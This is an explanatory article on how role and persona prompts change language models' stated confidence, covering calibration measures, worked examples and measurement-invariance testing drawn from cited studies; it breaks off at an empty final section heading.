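# How assigned roles and personas shift language model confidence and calibration

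## Personas, stated confidence and calibration

A large language model can report how likely its answer is to be right, and software can use that number to decide which answers a person should check. The same software often assigns the model a role, such as physics expert, financial analyst or helpful assistant. The role can change the number the model reports. A model may write "90% sure" when answering as an expert and "55% sure" when answering as a novice, even if it gets exactly the same questions right both times. Anyone who relies on the number then needs to know whether 80% means the same thing under every role, a property that psychometricians call measurement invariance.

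### Persona prompts

Most researchers use "persona prompt" to mean an instruction that gives the model an identity, such as "You are a physics expert". A role is a persona that consists of a job or a rank. Developers usually put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before anything the user types. The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes role-playing, in which the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, in which it belongs to the user. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) makes the same distinction between "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a fireman", in an experiment with 162 personas, of which 112 were occupations.

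Prompts that assign a role are nearly universal in deployed products. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis by Neumann and colleagues of 1,309 system prompts, from those of ChatGPT and Claude to those of single-purpose chatbots built by users. Over 90% contained role or identity instructions. Occupations are also common in multi-agent frameworks, where several instances of a model divide up a task. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) compares four published schemes for writing prompts, including Google Cloud's. Three have a slot for the model's identity, named "Profile", "Capacity and Role" and "Persona".

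Anthropic has changed the reasons it gives developers for using roles. An earlier, undated edition of its guide listed accuracy first, then tone and focus, and gave the example of a software licence. Without a role, the model summarized the contract and concluded that it seemed standard. When the prompt made it General Counsel of a Fortune 500 company, it rejected the same clauses and advised against signing. This is a vendor's example, and the second prompt also asked for a "professional opinion", so the role was not the only change. Still, it shows how a role can alter the firmness of an answer as well as its content. In *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025), Anthropic said heavy role prompting is often unnecessary with modern models and warned against personas such as an expert who "never makes mistakes". Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, recommends a role for focusing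 behaviour and tone and no longer mentions accuracy in that passage. A developer who follows it may choose a role only for its tone, without considering how it affects a confidence score.

### Ways of obtaining a confidence score

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage, known as its stated confidence. For example, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer to a four-option question. Their prompt explained that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess. This method works even on models whose internals are closed to outsiders. But models use the scale coarsely. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding by Dai that more than 78% of responses on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers. *An Analysis of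 Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also lists among its limitations the possibility that the percentage is a habit of speech learned in training, with little connection to any internal uncertainty.

On a verbal scale, the model states its confidence as a phrase instead of a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reproduces one such scale in full. The model sees the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" (a probability of 0.0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The ranges let the experimenter convert the phrases to numbers. Because the answer is already fixed when the model rates it, a persona introduced only at the rating step could change the confidence but not the answer.

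Token probabilities need no statement from the model at all. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For a free answer of $L$ tokens, Cacioli averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\text{NLP} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

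Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token and $t_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Many commercial providers do not release these probabilities. The probabilities reflect fluency as well as knowledge, so a common phrasing can score higher than an unusual one that is equally correct.

An experimenter can also measure confidence by running the same prompt many times and counting how often the model gives the same answer. This measure, called answer consistency, requires extra model calls and assigns full confidence to a mistake that the model repeats on every run.

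These methods can disagree about the same model. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared written percentages with token probabilities on exam questions in African languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 points for the written percentages and 43 for the token probabilities, while in English the two gaps were about equal. Each method had its own prompt, and the two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of the African-language questions, so the paper scored each prompt's confidence against its own answers. A study that compares personas therefore has to use the same method for every persona.

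There is some reason to expect the wording around a question to affect a model's stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) added attitude cues to prompts for three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The cues consistently raised stated confidence, and the paper concludes that a prompt's tone can weaken the link between a model's stated confidence and its internal probabilities. Merely asking for a confidence figure did not change accuracy. A persona such as "You are a leading expert" plausibly carries an attitude cue, although such a cue alone is not a persona.

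### Measures of calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. Let $p_i$ be its stated confidence on question $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the mean of the $y_i$. The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and a negative gap means it is underconfident. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a model that is overconfident by 20 points on half of the questions and underconfident by 20 points on the other half has a gap of zero.

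Calibration is a stricter notion: among all the answers at 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, with more weight for fuller bins:

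$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|$$

$|B_b|$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\bar{p}_b$ and $\bar{y}_b$ are the mean confidence and the accuracy of those answers. The result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

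The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Language models complicate this because they can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. If a model solves a question on 7 runs out of 10 and always states 70% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, even though its stated confidence exactly matches its success rate. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that subtracting the variance of the model's correctness from this score leaves the squared error between its stated confidence and its true success rate. In this example the variance is also 0.21, so the remaining error is zero. They therefore distinguish two targets for a confidence score: the chance that a particular answer is right, and the model's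 success rate on the question.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. None of the measures above isolates it. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

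### A worked example with three personas

A hypothetical model answers the same 100 questions as an expert, with no persona, and as a novice, and gets the same 60 right each time. Its stated confidence on every question is 90% as the expert, 75% with no persona, and 55% as the novice.

| Persona | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | ECE (points) | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
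| Expert | 90% | 60% | +30 | 30 | 0.330 | 0.5 |
| Default | 75% | 60% | +15 | 15 | 0.263 | 0.5 |
| Novice | 55% | 60% | −5 | 5 | 0.243 | 0.5 |

All the answers in a row fall into one bin, so the ECE is the size of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the squared gap plus 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the 0.24 stays the same whichever single figure the model repeats. The novice is the best calibrated of the three by both measures. But within each persona, right and wrong answers have the same stated confidence, so AUROC stays at 0.5 and the novice's figures are no better than the others' for identifying the 40 wrong answers. A rule that sends answers with stated confidence below 70% to a human reviewer would send all 100 from the novice and none from the expert.

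Under a fourth hypothetical persona, an examiner, the model still gets 60 answers right, but it states 95% confidence on each of those and 75% on each of the 40 wrong ones. Mean confidence is 87%, the gap is +27 and the ECE is 33, the worst of the four. But the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 85% would catch every mistake. Cacioli makes the same point with two imaginary models, one that reports 90% on everything and is right 90% of the time, and one that is less accurate and worse calibrated but clearly less confident when it is wrong. The first has the better ECE, but only the second's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust.

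A persona can change the level of stated confidence, as the expert and novice prompts do here, or how well confidence ranks the answers, as the examiner prompt does. It can also change accuracy. If the expert prompt raised the number of right answers from 60 to 75 and the model still stated 90% confidence, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 15, the same gap as in the default condition but with a different cause. With 60 right answers, subtracting 30 points from every expert score corrects the level, but if the scores are the same for every answer, subtraction cannot help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Experiments that compare personas therefore need to report stated confidence, accuracy and AUROC separately for each one.

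Judging calibration by the Brier score is risky because the score also depends on accuracy. Guessing at random on four-option questions and stating 25% confidence every time scores 0.1875. That is better than the novice's 0.243, although the novice is right more than twice as often. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, five of the 15 models scored worse than this guessing baseline. One was Claude Opus 4.1, with a Brier score of 0.191 and an accuracy of 67%. Stating 67% on every question would have given it a score of about 0.220, so its confidence did help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

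Confidence scores can also rank wrong answers above correct ones. In the case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged the age of a text's author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers, so a reviewer who checked only the low-confidence answers would have caught no more errors than by checking at random, or even fewer. This is one narrow task, but it shows that an AUROC of 0.5 can occur in practice.

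### Overconfidence in current models

Models in 2026 still tend to be overconfident even without an assigned persona. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages. Most of the models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39 points, and even the best calibrated, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, had an ECE of 34. The questions were deliberately hard, and question writers reviewed those that models answered too reliably, sometimes revising or replacing them. This selection makes overconfidence look larger than it would on everyday questions.

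On more ordinary work, the gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller and differs from model to model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer questions from a folder of synthetic financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, nearly the flat pattern of the worked example. Its mean confidence was 98.5, and 83% of its answers were right. Fable 5 spread its scores more widely, and its answers in the 90–100 range were right 95% of the time at a mean confidence of 94.5. The automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong when their format was unexpected, so the true gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be somewhat narrower.

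Some models are underconfident. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 34 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Interpreting a persona experiment therefore requires knowing how well calibrated the model was without the persona. Almost any prompt that makes an overconfident model sound less sure will narrow the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, whether or not the model gets better at spotting its errors. A novice persona could make calibration worse in an underconfident model like Opus 4.6.

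## Testing whether a confidence score means the same under every persona

A persona can raise a model's stated confidence in two ways. It can help the model bring more relevant knowledge to a question, which gives the answer stronger support and justifies a higher score. It can also make the model give a higher score to an answer with the same support, which changes what the score means.

Measurement invariance makes this distinction precise. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. Let $e$ be the strength of the model's evidence that its answer is right, $c$ its stated confidence and $p$ the persona. Stated confidence is invariant if

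$$F(c \mid e, p) = F(c \mid e)$$

for every persona and every level of evidence, where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, someone who already knew the evidence behind an answer would learn nothing more about the score from knowing the persona. The evidence is a latent variable, which means that researchers cannot observe it and have to infer it from the scores it influences.

Sühr and colleagues also give a simple linear model of how a latent variable produces a score. For confidence it becomes

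$$c = \alpha_p + \lambda_p\, e + \varepsilon$$

The intercept $\alpha_p$ is the score the model gives under persona $p$ when it has no evidence. The slope $\lambda_p$ is how many points the score rises as evidence goes from none to complete, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Under full invariance, the intercept, slope and noise are the same for every persona. A test of invariance allows them to differ between personas and checks whether they do.

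### A worked example with intercepts and slopes

The table shows a hypothetical model under its default persona and under two possible versions of an expert persona. Evidence ranges from 0 to 1.

| Persona | Intercept | Slope | Score at evidence 0.5 | Score at evidence 0.9 | Evidence behind a score of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20 | 70 | 55 | 83 | 0.86 |
| Shifted expert | 35 | 70 | 70 | 98 | 0.64 |
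| Flattened expert | 62 | 40 | 82 | 98 | 0.45 |

Subtracting 15 points from each of the shifted expert's scores gives the default scores, 55 and 83. The flattened expert's scores are 27 points too high at evidence of 0.5 and 15 points too high at 0.9, so no single subtraction corrects both. The correction also has to change the slope. Multiplying each score by 1.75 and then subtracting 88.5 gives 55 and 83. Both experts state 98% at evidence of 0.9, so a test with only easy questions could not distinguish them.

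Even the right correction does not fully restore a score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that right answers have evidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5, and that every score carries noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ignoring the cap at 100, the AUROC is 0.98 for the default persona and the shifted expert but 0.87 for the flattened expert. Rescaling the flattened expert's scores stretches the noise along with the signal, so its AUROC stays at 0.87.

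### Levels of invariance

Psychometricians test for invariance in steps. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, describe four levels and the comparisons that each one permits. Applied to personas, they are:

| Level | What has to be equal across personas | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores reflect which latent variable | Only the general structure |
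| Metric | Also the slopes | How much the evidence varies |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average evidence |
| Strict (or residual) | Also the amount of noise | Raw scores |

The shifted expert satisfies metric invariance with the default persona but not scalar invariance. A 10-point difference in confidence between two of its answers means the same as it does under the default persona, but a score of 80 does not. The flattened expert does not satisfy metric invariance.

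Strict invariance matters to anyone who applies a threshold. If two personas both have an intercept of 20 and a slope of 70, answers with evidence of 0.8 have an average score of 76 under each. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points under the first persona and 8 under the second, about 2% of these answers score above 80 under the first and 31% under the second.

For human respondents, the standard method is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers fit the model to all groups at once, then add equality constraints one set at a time and check how much each set worsens the fit. They often judge fit by the comparative fit index (CFI), which is roughly the share of misfit that the model removes relative to a baseline in which all the scores are unrelated. It runs from 0 to 1, and .95 or more conventionally counts as good. By the usual rule, if CFI falls by more than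 .010 when a set of constraints is added, that counts against those constraints. Cipriani and colleagues take this cut-off from a 2007 paper by Chen and add a limit of .015 on the rise in RMSEA, an index of misfit per degree of freedom. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, credit the CFI criterion to Cheung and Rensvold. A fall of .010 in CFI does not correspond to any fixed number of confidence points.

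A persona can also distort the scores on particular questions without changing the average. In psychometrics, a question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when groups that are equal on the quantity measured respond to it differently. Suppose a physicist persona raises the model's confidence by 15 points on physics questions and lowers it by 15 points on history questions, with no change in the evidence. On a test with equal numbers of each, mean confidence stays the same, but every score now means something different. DIF is uniform if the shift on a question is the same at every strength of evidence, and non-uniform if it varies. If the physicist persona instead gave the model better evidence on physics, its higher scores there would not be DIF.

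### Designing the test for a language model

No published study appears to have run this full sequence of tests on stated confidence across expert, manager and novice personas. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) comes closest, but it compares ways of asking for confidence, not personas. Its results and those of several questionnaire studies show the problems a direct test would have to address.

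#### Respondents

An invariance test on people compares many respondents in each group, but what should count as a respondent for a language model is an open problem, according to Sühr and colleagues. Some researchers treat each model as one individual, some treat the varied answers of a single model as a population, and others create respondents with persona prompts. Cipriani and colleagues warn that repeated runs of one model all sample the same fixed probability distribution, so the variation between runs is sampling noise, not a difference between individuals.

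Persona prompts may add little real variation in ability. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared high- and low-proficiency personas on reading-comprehension questions. Averaged across models, their accuracy differed by 0.56 percentage points. The personas changed some answers, but the questions they affected most were not the ones that best separate strong from weak human students.

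For confidence, questions can take the place of respondents, because evidence varies from question to question within one model much as a trait varies from person to person. Each row of the data is then one question with the model's answer, and the columns hold several ratings of that answer. The results apply to that model on that kind of question. A claim about models in general requires many models, and those from one developer are not independent cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) checked the effect of this dependence by refitting its five-factor structure 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time. In 13 of the 17 refits, every factor still closely matched the original.

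#### Several ratings of each answer

One rating per answer is too few to estimate the model. With the variance of the evidence fixed at 1, as is conventional, a single rating gives only one variance from which to estimate both a slope and an amount of noise. A steep slope with little noise can produce the same spread of scores as a shallow slope with a lot of noise. With $k$ ratings, there are $k(k+1)/2$ variances and covariances and $2k$ unknowns. Two ratings give 3 numbers for 4 unknowns, three give 6 for 6, and four give 10 for 8. Estimating the slopes within one persona therefore takes at least three ratings, and checking whether the ratings reflect a single underlying quantity takes at least four.

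The ratings must also reflect the same quantity, and in small models they may not. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass. They had registered in advance that the formats should correlate at .60 or more. The correlation was .13 between numbers and labels, .25 between labels and decisions, and −.07 between numbers and decisions. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models nevertheless passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90% or more. Ratings that disagree this much would probably fail at the configural level even without a persona.

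Larger models' confidence scores may depend less on how the prompt is worded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that confidence ratings from differently worded prompts agreed more consistently in larger models. Even in weak models, average overconfidence can persist when the wording changes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five small models on hard ten-option exam questions, where mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. All five remained overconfident under a differently constructed prompt, and the gap changed by less than 10 points for four of them. This fits with the low correlations in Ghosh and colleagues' data. If a model gives almost every answer a high score, changing the wording hardly affects its average score but can change how its answers rank by confidence.

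#### Several wordings of each persona

A difference in confidence between "You are a physics expert" and "You are a novice" could come from the wording of the prompts as well as from the roles. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured both kinds of effect on answers to two personality questionnaires. They combined five distinct personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona wording, the instruction, the question and the symbols for the answer options, and tested the combinations on 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of questions, changes that should make no difference explained more of the variation in answers than the personas did. A study of confidence therefore needs several wordings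 of each persona and of the rating prompt, to compare the difference between personas with the difference between wordings of the same persona.

A role can also imply attributes that the prompt doesn't state. Zhang and Ma point out in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) that a prompt giving an age of 65 may lead a model to make assumptions about retirement, health and income. "You are a senior manager" could likewise suggest an age, a gender or a decisive way of speaking. Adding personas such as "a hesitant senior manager" and "a self-assured intern" would help separate the effect of rank from the effect of manner.

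#### The same questions under every persona

Every persona normally answers the same questions, and a hard question lowers the model's confidence whether it is playing an expert or a novice. The usual multigroup analysis assumes separate respondents in each group, so it would misestimate the uncertainty in the differences between personas. The repeated-measures model that psychologists use when people take the same test several times avoids this problem. It analyzes all the personas together, with a separate evidence variable for each. These variables can correlate, and so can the noise in ratings that share a format. The equality constraints on slopes and intercepts then apply across personas within this analysis.

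One test has the model use the same persona for answering and rating, as in most deployed systems, but the persona may then change both the evidence and how the model reports it. Another test has the model answer without a persona and then rate that answer under each persona in turn, using the separate rating prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, so that only the rating can differ. The persona could still affect how the model evaluates the answer, so even this test does not hold the evidence strictly constant.

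#### Scores near 100%

Estimates of the slopes depend on how ratings vary together, and ratings bunched near 100% hardly vary. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with three to nine billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of their ratings were 95 or higher, and two of the models gave no rating below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, but the ranking depended on the few ratings below the ceiling. A persona comparison on such data might well find no difference in slopes simply because the ratings had almost no variation.

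Larger models' confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones better, although they too cluster on a few high numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found AUROC values from 0.74 to 0.88. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

A ceiling can also make a difference in intercepts look like a difference in slopes. The shifted expert in the worked example reaches 100 at evidence of 0.93 and stays there. Between evidence of 0.9 and 1, the default score rises from 83 to 90, while the expert's rises only from 98 to 100. Ignoring the cap would make the expert's slope look flatter and lead to wrongly rejecting metric invariance. Subtracting 15 from the expert's score also no longer recovers the default score, since at evidence of 1 it gives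 85 instead of 90.

Harder questions would help by bringing scores down, and a different scale might also help. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model, judged by metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model performs the task itself. Efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 in LLaMA-4-Maverick. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not help, since the ratings stayed bunched near the top. Metacognitive efficiency is based on a measure called meta-d′, which is designed to exclude any general tendency to give high or low ratings, so in principle meta-d′ should stay the same when a persona only shifts the intercept.

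Switching to verbal labels can also lower accuracy. When Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten verbal classes, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, although models had scored 59–76% with the percentage prompt. The new prompt asked for confidence in "the answer above" and forbade explanation, which suits a separate rating step better than one in which the model must also answer. Any study that changes the scale has to check that accuracy has not changed too.

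### Testing against right and wrong answers

Factor analysis compares ratings only with one another. Where the right answers are known, researchers can instead ask whether a given score predicts the same accuracy under every persona. They fit a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a right answer:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 (c-80) + \beta_2\, p + \beta_3\, (c-80)\, p$$

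Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is stated confidence in percent, and $p$ is 1 for the expert persona and 0 for the default. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the difference between the personas in the log-odds of being right at a stated confidence of 80%. If it is negative, answers given at 80% confidence are right less often under the expert persona. The interaction $\beta_3$ is the difference between the personas in how much the log-odds change with each extra point of confidence. If both coefficients are zero, a score predicts the same accuracy under the two personas. The analysis has to allow for correlation between answers to the same question, for example by clustering the standard errors by question.

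This test needs only one rating per answer and directly addresses the practical problem. If evidence in the worked example equals the chance of being right, answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 86% of the time under the default persona, 64% under the shifted expert and 45% under the flattened expert.

However, a confidence score can measure evidence in the same way under two personas and still predict different accuracy. The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in the 1990s that, in a model with one latent variable, equal measurement and equal prediction can both hold only under restrictive conditions when the groups differ on that variable. This is because the best estimate from a noisy score depends partly on the group's average. Suppose two personas have the same intercept of 20, the same slope of 70 and the same noise, with a standard deviation of 7 points, so that measurement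 is strictly invariant. Suppose also that the expert prompt really improves the model's evidence, which averages 0.7 under the expert persona and 0.5 under the novice, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1 under each. Taken at face value, a score of 76 indicates evidence of 0.8. But noise and real differences in evidence contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the best estimate is halfway between 0.8 and the persona's average, which gives 0.75 for the expert and 0.65 for the novice. If evidence equals the chance of being right, a score of 76 therefore predicts 75% accuracy under the expert persona and 65% under the novice.

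Comparing regressions across personas therefore tests for equal prediction but does not prove whether a persona distorts reporting. Equal prediction and equal measurement no longer conflict if the personas have the same distribution of evidence, which is another reason to have them rate the same fixed answers. Deciding which answers to send for review requires equal prediction, while studying how a persona affects the model's reporting requires equal measurement.

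### Invariance tests on simulated respondents

Researchers have already run invariance tests on models that fill in questionnaires while posing as people. Cipriani and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to answer as British adults of a given age and gender, and in most cases a given ethnicity. Each of their four studies had about 300 simulated respondents, whose answers the researchers averaged over three wordings of the prompt. They then tested whether the questionnaires worked in the same way for simulated men and women. The CFI at each level was:

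| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of climate change | .827 | about .82 | .640 | .554 |
| Self-rated computer skills | .954 | .953 | .932 | .931 |
| Shame and guilt over using AI | .993 | .995 | .994 | .996 |
| Anxiety about AI | .972 | .970 | .967 | .965 |

On the computer-skills questionnaire, requiring equal slopes lowered the CFI by .001, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by .021, twice what the rule allows. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledged limited evidence for scalar invariance but still counted their hypothesis of invariance across gender as supported, even though the scalar level fails by their own criterion. Part of any difference in average score between the simulated men and women could therefore reflect how they use the scale rather than how they rate their skills. The climate questionnaire failed more clearly,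 and its structure fitted poorly to begin with. The two questionnaires about AI passed at every level, but the researchers had built them from simulated answers, which favours a good fit.

In the two questionnaires that failed, differences in the intercepts accounted for most of the failure, as with the shifted expert. But gender is a much weaker cue to competence than "expert" or "novice", and attitudes have no right answers to check them against. The result makes a scalar failure across expert and novice personas plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

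In a harder test, Zhang and Ma gave models detailed survey data about real people, had them answer as those people, and compared these "digital twins" with the people themselves. They used networks instead of factor analysis, with each questionnaire item as a node and related items forming communities. Configural invariance means the same communities appear in both networks, and metric invariance means each item is equally well connected within its community. On a 44-item personality inventory, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the expected five communities with all seven amounts of background information, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so with only one. No comparison between twins and humans reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different connections. On a second inventory, fewer than half of the items differed.

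These results are not directly comparable with the seemingly better ones for simulated men and women. Cipriani and colleagues' gender test compared two simulated groups from the same model, while Zhang and Ma compared models with people. Zhang and Ma also tested each item separately, which can expose differences that an overall index such as the CFI misses. A comparison of expert and novice personas within one model is more like the gender test.

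Zhang and Ma left out the scalar and strict levels because the twins' answers varied much less than people's, and they argue that this compression alone would produce unequal intercepts and noise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found similar compression in 37 models that answered as Lithuanian employees. The standard deviation of a simulated respondent's answers was 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real employees. Researchers studying digital twins can treat compression as a known flaw and study the rest of the structure. In a confidence study, though, compression near the top of the scale is part of the problem because it affects which answers pass a threshold.

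Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested the effect of a job role directly, by changing one field of an otherwise identical employee profile and having the models fill in the questionnaires again. Changing the role moved the answers by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the 0.46 that separated the corresponding groups of real employees. Changing the gender moved them by only 0.06. A single word about rank can therefore shift how a model rates attitudes and performance at work. The experiment does not show whether the role changed the attitude the model portrayed or only how the model used the scale. Separating the two would take an invariance test.

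### Whether invariance tests suit language models

Sühr and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in July 2025, argue that a questionnaire is calibrated on a particular population, and that it makes no sense to compare scores between populations until someone has shown that the questionnaire works the same way in both. Their example is an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Among people, the item's loading on open-mindedness (the slope in standardized units) is .60, so the trait explains about 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so the trait explains only about 6%. They also had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They conclude that the questionnaire cannot measure GPT-4's personality, whether the problem is the item or the assumption that the model has such a trait.

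Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reject invariance tests for models that simulate people. They call the use of factor analysis to judge a model's ability "both trivial and irrelevant". Human data often fail such tests too. In one cross-national study that they cite, the comparative fit index (CFI) for extraversion and openness was generally below .90. They argue that expecting simulations to be more uniform than humans would lead researchers to dismiss a method that is still improving. They prefer measures that register gradual progress, such as whether simulated personality changes with age as it does in human surveys.

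This objection has some force against pass-or-fail verdicts. In the *LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* study, the five factors reappeared when the researchers split the data in half, yet the CFI was only .813 even after they trimmed the questionnaire to 30 items. A low index therefore does not necessarily mean that there is no stable structure. But Bai and colleagues are concerned with how closely a simulation approaches human personality. Testing a confidence score involves comparing personas of the same model, which does not require a match with humans, and the scores can be checked against a record of right and wrong answers. Someone who applies one threshold to several roles assumes that the score means the same under each of them, and only a test can support that assumption. The objection's call for measures of degree is still worth keeping, because a report that the expert persona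 adds 15 points to the intercept is more useful than a report that scalar invariance failed.

Sühr and colleagues' concern gains support from the largest study of the kind. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires and behavioural tasks. They modelled the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

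$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is a bias toward one end of the scale and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the worry item and disagrees with the reversed one. A respondent with a bias toward agreement agrees with both.

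The correlation $\rho$ between average answers to the two kinds of item is therefore negative if traits dominate and positive if bias dominates, and the share of variation due to bias is $(1+\rho)/2$. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among 20,993 people (a bias share of 9%) and +.68 among the models (84%). Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. The bias was smaller in proprietary models but still present. It also made questionnaires look reliable. Models' answers were highly consistent when all the items pointed in the same direction, but consistency fell to about zero when half of them were reversed.

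Meyer and colleagues tested models without personas and did not measure confidence in answers, but their bias term works just like the intercept in the confidence model. A persona that changed this bias would raise or lower every confidence score regardless of the evidence. In a study that treated models as respondents, answers to several paraphrases of "How sure are you?" could agree only because each model favours one end of the scale.

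Researchers can check for a bias toward high numbers by asking separately for the probability $R$ that an answer is right and the probability $W$ that it is wrong, both in percent. The bias raises both numbers, while a real change in judgement moves them in opposite directions. The bias is $(R+W-100)/2$, and the confidence without it is $(R+100-W)/2$. Suppose the default persona gives 75 and 25, which show no bias. If an expert persona gives 90 and 25, the bias is 7.5 points and the corrected confidence is 82.5, so half of the 15-point rise comes from the bias. If it gives 90 and 10, there is no bias, and the persona has raised the model's confidence by the full 15 points. Whether that higher confidence is justified depends on how many of the answers are right.

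## Expert, layman and demographic personas on science exams

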